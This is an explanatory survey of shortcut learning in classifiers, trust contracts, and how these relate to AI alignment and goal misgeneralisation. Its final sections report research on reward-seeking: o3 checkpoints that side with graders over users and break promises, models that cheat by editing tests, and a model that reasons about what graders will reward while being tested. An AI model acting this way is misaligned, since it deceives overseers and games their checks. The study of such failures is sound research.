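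The results on real text were more modest. Models trained on SNLI this way did better than ordinary ones on 9 of 12 other test sets, by 0.2 to 6.5 points, but the researchers had tuned the settings separately for each test set, using examples similar to those in it. Accuracy on SNLI fell by 0.2 to 2.3 points. It also fell by 1.75 points on the hard SNLI examples, which fastText had mislabelled and where relying less on the hypothesis might have been expected to help. Belinkov and colleagues warn that a representation can still contain a bias even when the opposing classifier can't detect it, and that some biases are worth keeping if the model will only be used on data like its training data.

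### Looking for cues that stay the same

Invariant risk minimisation, the method that Arjovsky and colleagues tested on coloured digits, compares environments instead of using labels for the cue. In its practical form, it minimises

Σ over e of [ R_e(f) + λ · (slope of R_e(w · f) at w = 1)² ]

where R_e is the loss in environment e, f is the network's output, w is a number that multiplies the output, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If making the network more or less confident would lower the loss in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the network pays a penalty.

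Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other. The best score for a network that used only colour would be ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the first set and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second, so no single score would suit both. Shape matched the label 75% of the time in both sets. A network that used only shape could therefore avoid the penalty, because its best score would be ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in each.

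If colour had matched the label 90% of the time in both sets, the same calculation would have made it look as stable as shape. A large network can also become almost certain of the correct label for every training example. The loss and its slope are then close to zero in every environment, so the penalty almost disappears, whichever cues the network uses.

Results on realistic data are mixed. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods when researchers knew only some of the relevant groups. On chest X-rays with known race labels, invariant risk minimisation raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 71.4% but lowered average accuracy from 88.6% to 81.0%. On records of heart patients, where the method had no group labels during training, its worst-group accuracy was 44.8%, compared with 91.1% for ordinary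 training.

### When nobody has labelled the cue

Training to reduce error on the worst-performing known group can harm a group that nobody has identified. Gourabathina and colleagues prove a general version of this result, and a simple case shows why it happens. Suppose three groups are equally common, and the rule with the lowest possible average error has error rates of 4%, 20% and 6% on them, an average of 10%. A builder who knows only the first two groups switches to a rule with an error rate of 8% on each. Since no rule has an average error below 10%, the new rule's error rate on the third group must be at least 14%. The proof shows only that such a group can exist, not that every unknown group is harmed.

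Some methods train without group labels by treating a model's mistakes as a sign of which examples belong to neglected groups. Just Train Twice trains one network, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 86.7% when researchers used group labels to choose its settings. In Gourabathina and colleagues' test without those labels, it was 71.2%, barely above the 69.1% of ordinary training. Part of the drop from 86.7% may be because they reran the method themselves. Still, a method that doesn't use group labels in training may depend on them for tuning.

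Gourabathina and colleagues' own method, MARLA, did not show this drop. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.1% without group labels and 90.7% with them. MARLA gives more weight to held-out examples to whose correct label the network assigns a low probability, finds the directions in which their features vary most, and adjusts the network's output only along those directions. The method assumes that these examples come mainly from the neglected groups, which may not be true if some labels are wrong. It also can't recover a feature that the network never learned.

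Approximate knowledge of the cue can help too. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where gender was the unintended cue. Worst-group accuracy was 37.8% with ordinary training, 86.7% with group DRO using gender labels, and 78.9% with group DRO using labels for lipstick and four unrelated attributes instead. Lipstick is closely linked to gender in such photographs, so this result is weak evidence about cues for which nobody has a good substitute.

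Wan and colleagues instead use attribution maps to train networks on rare classes, without any cue labels. For each picture of a rare class, their method finds the common classes to which the network gives the highest probabilities and combines the maps for those classes, giving more weight to smooth, concentrated ones. It then trains the network to produce a similar map for the rare class. This could make the network less likely to use a wide stretch of ocean as evidence for a speedboat. But it might not reduce reliance on a hospital tag, which would also produce a smooth, concentrated map.

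### Replacing one shortcut with another

After a cue is removed, a model can reduce its remaining errors by learning other cues, and the next easiest to learn may also be unintended. For example, McCoy and colleagues added passive sentences to BERT's training data to weaken its word-overlap shortcut, but BERT apparently learned a new shortcut from them.

Balancing a dataset by discarding examples can also create new cues by chance. Making the four groups in Waterbirds equal in size would leave only 56 pictures in each, or 224 of the 4,795 training pictures. If 1,000 irrelevant properties each appeared in a random half of the pictures, about three would predict the label with at least 60% accuracy in a set of 224, while almost certainly none would in the full set. Even so, Kirichenko and colleagues cite a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% on Waterbirds for a pretrained network trained on such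 a subset. A network without pretraining would be more vulnerable to these chance cues.

### From Waterbirds to other data

Waterbirds is an unusually favourable test because it has one dominant unintended cue, which researchers know and can label, and a balanced validation set. Sagawa and colleagues note that tuning would probably be harder and noisier if the validation set were skewed like the training set, as it often would be in practice.

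A method that works well on Waterbirds can do worse than ordinary training on other data. Automatic Feature Reweighting, which retrains the last layer with extra weight on examples with a high loss, scored 90.4% in the worst group on Waterbirds, compared with 69.1% for ordinary training. On the heart patients' records, it scored 87.6%, compared with 93.3% for ordinary training. The method was tuned with group labels in both cases, and without them it scored 52.7% on the heart records.

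A method that reduces reliance on one cue may not help with other shifts in the data. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on pictures with random backgrounds. Accuracy improved significantly on objects with unfamiliar backgrounds, but only slightly on ImageNet-R, a test set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions that differ from the original images mainly in ways other than background.

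## What good performance justifies trusting, and the link to alignment

No current method removes every unintended cue, so people who use a trained model have to decide what they can rely on it for. A good test score can justify relying on the model for one purpose but not another.

### Trust in a stated contract

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in terms of a contract, a stated expectation about how a model will behave. A person trusts a model with a contract if they believe the model can keep to it and they accept the risk that it won't. The model is trustworthy for that contract if it really can keep to it. On this view, nobody can judge whether a model deserves trust without first stating the contract.

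For the pneumonia classifier that had learned to tell two hospitals apart, one contract might be that it ranks new X-rays from those hospitals well. Its high AUC on the combined images supports that. Another might be that it works equally well in Indiana, but its AUC there was lower. A third might be that its answers depend on signs of disease in the lungs. The high AUC can't support this third contract, because the classifier achieved much of it by distinguishing the hospitals.

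A model with a poor overall score can still meet a narrower contract. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that is right only half the time but is more accurate for some applicants than others. If it is right for 90% of one group and 10% of another group of the same size, a lender who knows this can rely on it for the first group.

Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if it depends on the model's ability to keep to the contract. They suggest measuring how much people trust a model, making the model better or worse, and then measuring trust again. If people trust a model because its interface looks professional, worse predictions will not change their trust, so it was unwarranted even if the original predictions were good.

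Suppose a hospital replaces a classifier that recognises scanners with one that recognises diseased lungs, and both score the same on the hospital's own images. A doctor who looks only at that score will trust the two equally. That trust may be warranted if the contract is about accuracy at that hospital, but not if it is about how the classifier reaches its answers.

People can also trust a model because they understand how it reaches its answers and approve of the method. This requires them to know what a good method would look like. For example, a user might expect a text classifier to ignore the number of commas. A layperson can follow a small decision tree, but can't tell whether it decides well without knowing how an expert would decide. Nobody has such expectations about pixel patterns that look like noise, so tests of its behaviour are the only basis for trusting a classifier that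 relies on them.

### What each kind of test supports

Jacovi and colleagues list three assumptions that people make when they use test data as evidence for a contract. The data must have correct labels and represent the cases that the contract covers. Those cases must not change much over time. A good result on the chosen measure must also mean that the model keeps to the contract. Different contracts therefore need different tests:

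| Contract | Test that could support it |
|---|---|
| Accurate on average on data from the same source | Same-distribution test |
| Accurate for a particular group | Test with enough members of that group |
| Accurate at new hospitals | Test at several hospitals that supplied no training data |
| Answers do not depend on a named cue | Pairs of inputs that differ only in that cue |

High average accuracy is weak evidence about small groups. A model that is right for 95% of patients could be wrong for every member of a group that makes up 5% of them. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate in a group is below 5%, a tester would need to test about 59 members of the group and find no errors, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If the group makes up 1% of patients, a random test set would need about 5,900 patients to include that many.

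The number of hospitals tested can matter more than the number of X-rays for predicting how well a classifier will work at new hospitals. Suppose a classifier does well at ten hospitals chosen at random. It could still fail at 26% of all hospitals, because a classifier with that failure rate would do well at all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Collecting more X-rays from the same ten hospitals would not rule this out.

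### How people generalise from a few answers

People often extend their trust in a model to tasks that nobody has tested. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how they do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 responses, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks. For most random pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one did not change people's estimates for the other, so the researchers focused on pairs where it probably would.

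They trained BERT on these responses to predict how people would revise their estimates. It predicted a change of mind 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. The researchers then used it to simulate people's confidence in eight language models. If y is 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it doesn't, and b is a person's confidence that it will, the score before rescaling is

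y · b + α · (1 − y)(1 − b)

The number α sets how much mistakes matter. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when their confidence is at least α/(1 + α). The table shows three of the eight models, with higher scores meaning that confidence was better placed:

| Model | User needs 50% confidence | User needs 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
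| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models when mistakes carried a small penalty and lowest when they carried a large one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can make people overconfident. But the evidence for this ranking is weak. When α is 99, the score is close to the average doubt people have about questions the model gets wrong. People's simulated confidence in those wrong answers was therefore a little over 60% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca, with a difference of only one or two percentage points. The estimate also used just 500 sampled pairs of questions per model.

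The paper also shows why a more capable model can do worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user might correctly ask the first model only arithmetic questions but assume that the second can do all three subjects. The first model is then always right. If the user asks the second model equal numbers of questions on each subject, it is right two thirds of the time, even though it can answer everything the first can.

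Llama 2 70B correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in a football puzzle but failed on an almost identical one. The model is now old, so its results are little evidence about current ones. People who judge a model as they would judge a person will still misjudge it if it relies on a shortcut. They expect it to fail on hard questions, but it fails when the cue it relies on is misleading, even if the question is easy for a person.

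### When an unintended rule is good enough

Some contracts permit unintended rules. If a hospital needs accurate predictions only on its own images, and those images stay the same, the best rule is the one that scores highest on them, whichever cues it relies on. Mouton and colleagues reached this conclusion about networks that relied on fragile pixel patterns. People also recognise objects partly from their backgrounds, so it would be odd to forbid classifiers from ever doing so.

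An unintended cue might also be a valid sign that experts have missed. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a model trained to classify medical samples can reveal correlations that give researchers leads about causes, even if the model is no use for its original task. The networks that predicted patients' race from X-rays also detected a real pattern that radiologists could not see. Builders who allowed only the signs that experts already recognise would miss such discoveries.

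The first of these arguments depends on conditions staying the same, which somebody has to check. Jacovi and colleagues regard the data a model receives in use as the most realistic test data. But users can't choose which cases turn up, and the correct labels may be unknown. A hospital that buys a new scanner might not find out for some time that its classifier has become less accurate.

A hospital that monitors a classifier's average error rate can also miss a serious change. Suppose the error rate rises from 5% to 50% for a group that makes up 5% of patients and stays at 5% for everyone else. The overall rate rises only to about 7%. In a monthly sample of 200 labelled cases, chance alone would typically move a 5% error rate by about 1.5 percentage points, so the hospital could easily overlook the rise.

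A shortcut's errors fall mainly on the people for whom the cue is misleading. If a model detects collapsed lungs by looking for chest tubes, its errors fall mainly on untreated patients, while its accuracy on patients with tubes keeps the average high. A contract about average accuracy is not enough, because the errors and the benefits fall on different patients. Untreated patients need a separate contract, but nobody would think to write one without knowing that the model relied on the tube. It is therefore hard to justify calling a shortcut harmless before identifying the cue.

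### Whether a shortcut is a failure of alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, define this problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy used for learning. One of their examples is a cow detector that relies on grass, so on their definition a classifier's shortcut is an alignment failure.

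An earlier paper by the same two researchers and a co-author, *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020), drew the boundary more narrowly by distinguishing "strategic" from "agnostic" misalignment. Misalignment is strategic when a system changes the world as part of maximising its reward. It is agnostic when training does not change the world but harm follows later, as it can with any technology.

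They illustrate strategic misalignment with a fleet of self-driving cars that keep learning on the road. The cars receive rewards for avoiding accidents, driving at the legal speed and moving smoothly. The cars could earn a nearly perfect reward by stopping until their passengers got out, then locking the doors and driving along the highway empty. A classifier trained on labelled photographs can't do anything like this, because its answers don't affect which photographs it receives.

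Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that learning from a fixed source of data is not strategic, and they described such systems as safe. Safe here means only that training gives the system no incentive to change the world. A system that is safe in this sense can still harm a patient by missing their pneumonia. Whether a classifier is safe in this sense also depends on how people use it. A reward model learns from fixed comparisons, but once builders use it to train a language model, its scores change the answers it has to score.

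### Outer and inner alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) divides the alignment problem in two. Outer alignment is the match between what the programmers intend and the objective that training uses to select a model. Inner alignment is the match between that training objective and the objective the trained model pursues.

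Inner alignment in this sense concerns only optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Good results alone don't make something an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person designed it to, but it does not search for ways to hold water. Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers are generally not optimisers either. A network that labels cows by the grass behind them therefore has no inner alignment problem, because it has no objective of its own to be misaligned.

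Their example of an inner failure still closely resembles a shortcut. Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in a maze where every door is red. Reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might head for the red objects.

The two main causes of shortcuts roughly parallel this division. Structural conflict resembles an outer failure because the training objective favours the unintended cue, as it favoured colour in the digits with partly random labels, so even a perfect learner would rely on that cue. In underspecification, the intended rule also scores well but training produces a different one, which resembles an inner failure. The parallel is in how each failure arises and does not imply that a classifier has goals.

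### Costs built into the loss function

A model can also turn out badly because of how its builders wrote an objective into the loss function, even if they wrote it correctly. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, studied a common practice in medical classification. If missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as costly as a false alarm, builders often give pneumonia cases 99 times the weight in training. The alternative is to train with the ordinary loss and apply the weights to the model's probabilities afterwards. For two classes, a probability q of pneumonia then becomes

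99q / (99q + 1 − q)

The researchers judged both methods by the weighted loss. Weighted training optimizes that loss directly, but it still did worse than applying the weights afterwards. On chest X-rays with the weight on pneumonia, the average test loss over five runs was 0.805 with weighted training and 0.749 with weights applied afterwards, or 7% lower. With the weight on cats in CIFAR-10, applying the weights afterwards gave a 27% lower loss. The effect on final decisions was smaller. It was clear for pneumonia, but the two methods did equally well on average for two of the other chest conditions.

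Autor and colleagues explain this by noting that a loss function affects both which answer the model gives and how much the model gains from learning to tell cases apart. Suppose a feature of an X-ray raises the chance of pneumonia from 10% to 50%. By the formula above, the weighted prediction rises only from about 92% to 99%. The model would classify both cases as pneumonia with high confidence anyway, so training does little to make it learn the feature. The experiments compare results and do not test this explanation directly.

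Averaging can cause a different mismatch, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua show with a car that learns to imitate human drivers. Suppose a hazard occurs in one in 10,000 driving situations, and a model's probability for the correct manoeuvre falls from 99% to 50%. Its loss in that situation rises by ln(0.99/0.5) = 0.68, which adds only 0.00007 to the average. A slight improvement in predicting how people drift within a wide lane could outweigh this increase, so the more dangerous model could have the better score.

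### Goal misgeneralisation

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes failures like the one in the maze without assuming anything about how a model works internally. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model can do the intended task in a new situation but behaves as though it had a different goal, one that also led to good performance in training.

In the main example, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it shares its world with a bot that already knows the order, and it learns to follow the bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that used a wrong order, the agent kept following it and collected repeated penalties, although it could observe them. It still navigated skilfully around obstacles. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they count as a loss of capability rather than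 a misgeneralised goal.

More varied training solved the problem in one case. Agents in a grid world earned rewards for collecting apples and penalties when monsters caught them, and they could pick up shields against the monsters. Some agents trained only on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, these agents kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

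A language model made a similar mistake without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which the model asked for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer.

Some classifiers come close to meeting this definition. Shah and colleagues provisionally count a model as capable of a task if it can do the task well after a little extra training. They also look for some other task that the model does almost perfectly in the new situation. Kirichenko and colleagues' networks, trained on images of a digit above an item of clothing, seem to meet both conditions. They followed the digit so closely that they scored 0% when it was misleading, yet they could use the clothing after only the last layer was retrained. An ordinary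 Waterbirds network fits the definition less well. It is right about three quarters of the time even in its worst group, so "label the background" is a poor description of what it does.

Shah and colleagues warn that competently pursuing the wrong goal can be worse than acting at random. In the sphere task, an agent that did nothing would usually have scored about zero, while the one that followed the wrong bot scored far below zero. The network that relied on misleading colours also did far worse than guessing.

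### Alignment as generalisation across requirements

In October 2026, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua proposed treating alignment as a form of generalisation. Instead of trying to express everything people want in a single objective, builders would write many separate requirements. Each requirement has its own loss function ℓ, its own source of examples D, and a threshold τ for the highest acceptable average loss. The aim is to find a model h that minimises the probability of violating a randomly chosen requirement:

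P( E[ℓ(h, x)] > τ )

E is the average over examples x from that requirement's own source. For a cow detector, recognising cows on grass and on sand could be separate requirements. A detector that relied on grass would pass the first and fail the second, and greater accuracy on grass would not make up for that failure. For the car, avoiding rare hazards would be a requirement with its own test data, so good results in routine driving could not hide a failure.

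This amounts to a large set of contracts, and the proposal includes a way to check them. Suppose testers draw 120 new requirements at random, test a finished model on 139 examples of each, and accept it only if it passes them all. If losses are between 0 and 1, the proposal's theorem implies that a model that misses more than 5% of all requirements by more than 0.05 would pass with probability at most 5%. The check takes 16,680 examples in total and works for models of any kind or size.

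The guarantee covers only the kinds of requirement that the builders could have drawn. If none of them involves an unusual background, a detector that relies on grass can pass every test. The proposal lets builders rigorously test a model against requirements they can describe, but it does not identify cues they have overlooked. The paper suggests that an AI agent could propose requirements, but warns that the agent might have the same blind spots as the model being tested. It also leaves open when training on some requirements makes a model meet others.

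### Models that follow the grader

Researchers can test the comparison between classifiers and more capable systems. In reinforcement learning, a language model produces outputs, an automated grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that learns to do whatever its grader rewards with the pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise hospitals. As long as the grader rewards what users want, such a model behaves the same way as one that follows users.

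To distinguish the two, the researchers trained copies of a model on invented documents about what different parties wanted. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and users who preferred another. For a second copy, they swapped the preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies could not simply imitate an example. If R is how often a copy uses the first style, the measure is

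R(grader wants it, users don't) − R(users want it, grader doesn't)

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The researchers first tried the method on three models they had trained, one each to please the grader, users and the developer's leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison, except that the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

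They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader over users, the company's leadership and even EU law. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader, which suggests that the later versions had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

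In another experiment, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
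|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version did what the grader rewarded, whether or not that was honesty. Its good behaviour when the grader rewarded honesty was therefore weak evidence that it would be honest when it expected a different reward. The researchers found a similar pattern in a test where the model could falsify a report.

These results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The evidence for an increase was mixed on two of the four main sets of coding tests. Later versions might also have absorbed the documents better, although Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and found it did not account for the results. Further support comes from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. In one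 comparison of coding style, this training raised the average difference in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

### What carries over from classifiers

A model trained to satisfy a grader can have the same basic problem as an image classifier that identifies cows by the grass around them, and testers can check for it in the same way. They have to use cases where what the grader rewards differs from what users want, just as they test the classifier on images of cows away from grass.

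Builders can weaken a classifier's reliance on grass by adding correctly labelled pictures of cows on sand, because a rule based on grass gets those pictures wrong. The same remedy doesn't work for a model that follows its grader, because the grader scores the new examples too. If the model correctly predicts the score, it does as well on those examples as a model that does what the builders intended. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that more varied training would be enough.

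A model that follows its grader also has no fixed cue for testers to look for. Grass looks much the same across photographs, but the model's estimate of what the grader will reward can change with the task. Following the grader could lead the model to behave honestly in one setting and break a promise in another. Good scores are weak evidence of what the model will do where there is no grader.

An agent's mistakes can also change the situations it meets next, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photograph does not make the next one harder. In another of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. As it got better at chopping, it cut down nearly all of them and then earned almost nothing for a long time.

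Finally, a language model may recognise that it is being tested. In one example that Højmark and colleagues selected, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice. A test that stated what each side wanted would have counted this as following the user. The researchers put that information into training documents partly to avoid this problem, but they are unsure whether this will keep working, because more capable models might notice that someone had altered their beliefs.
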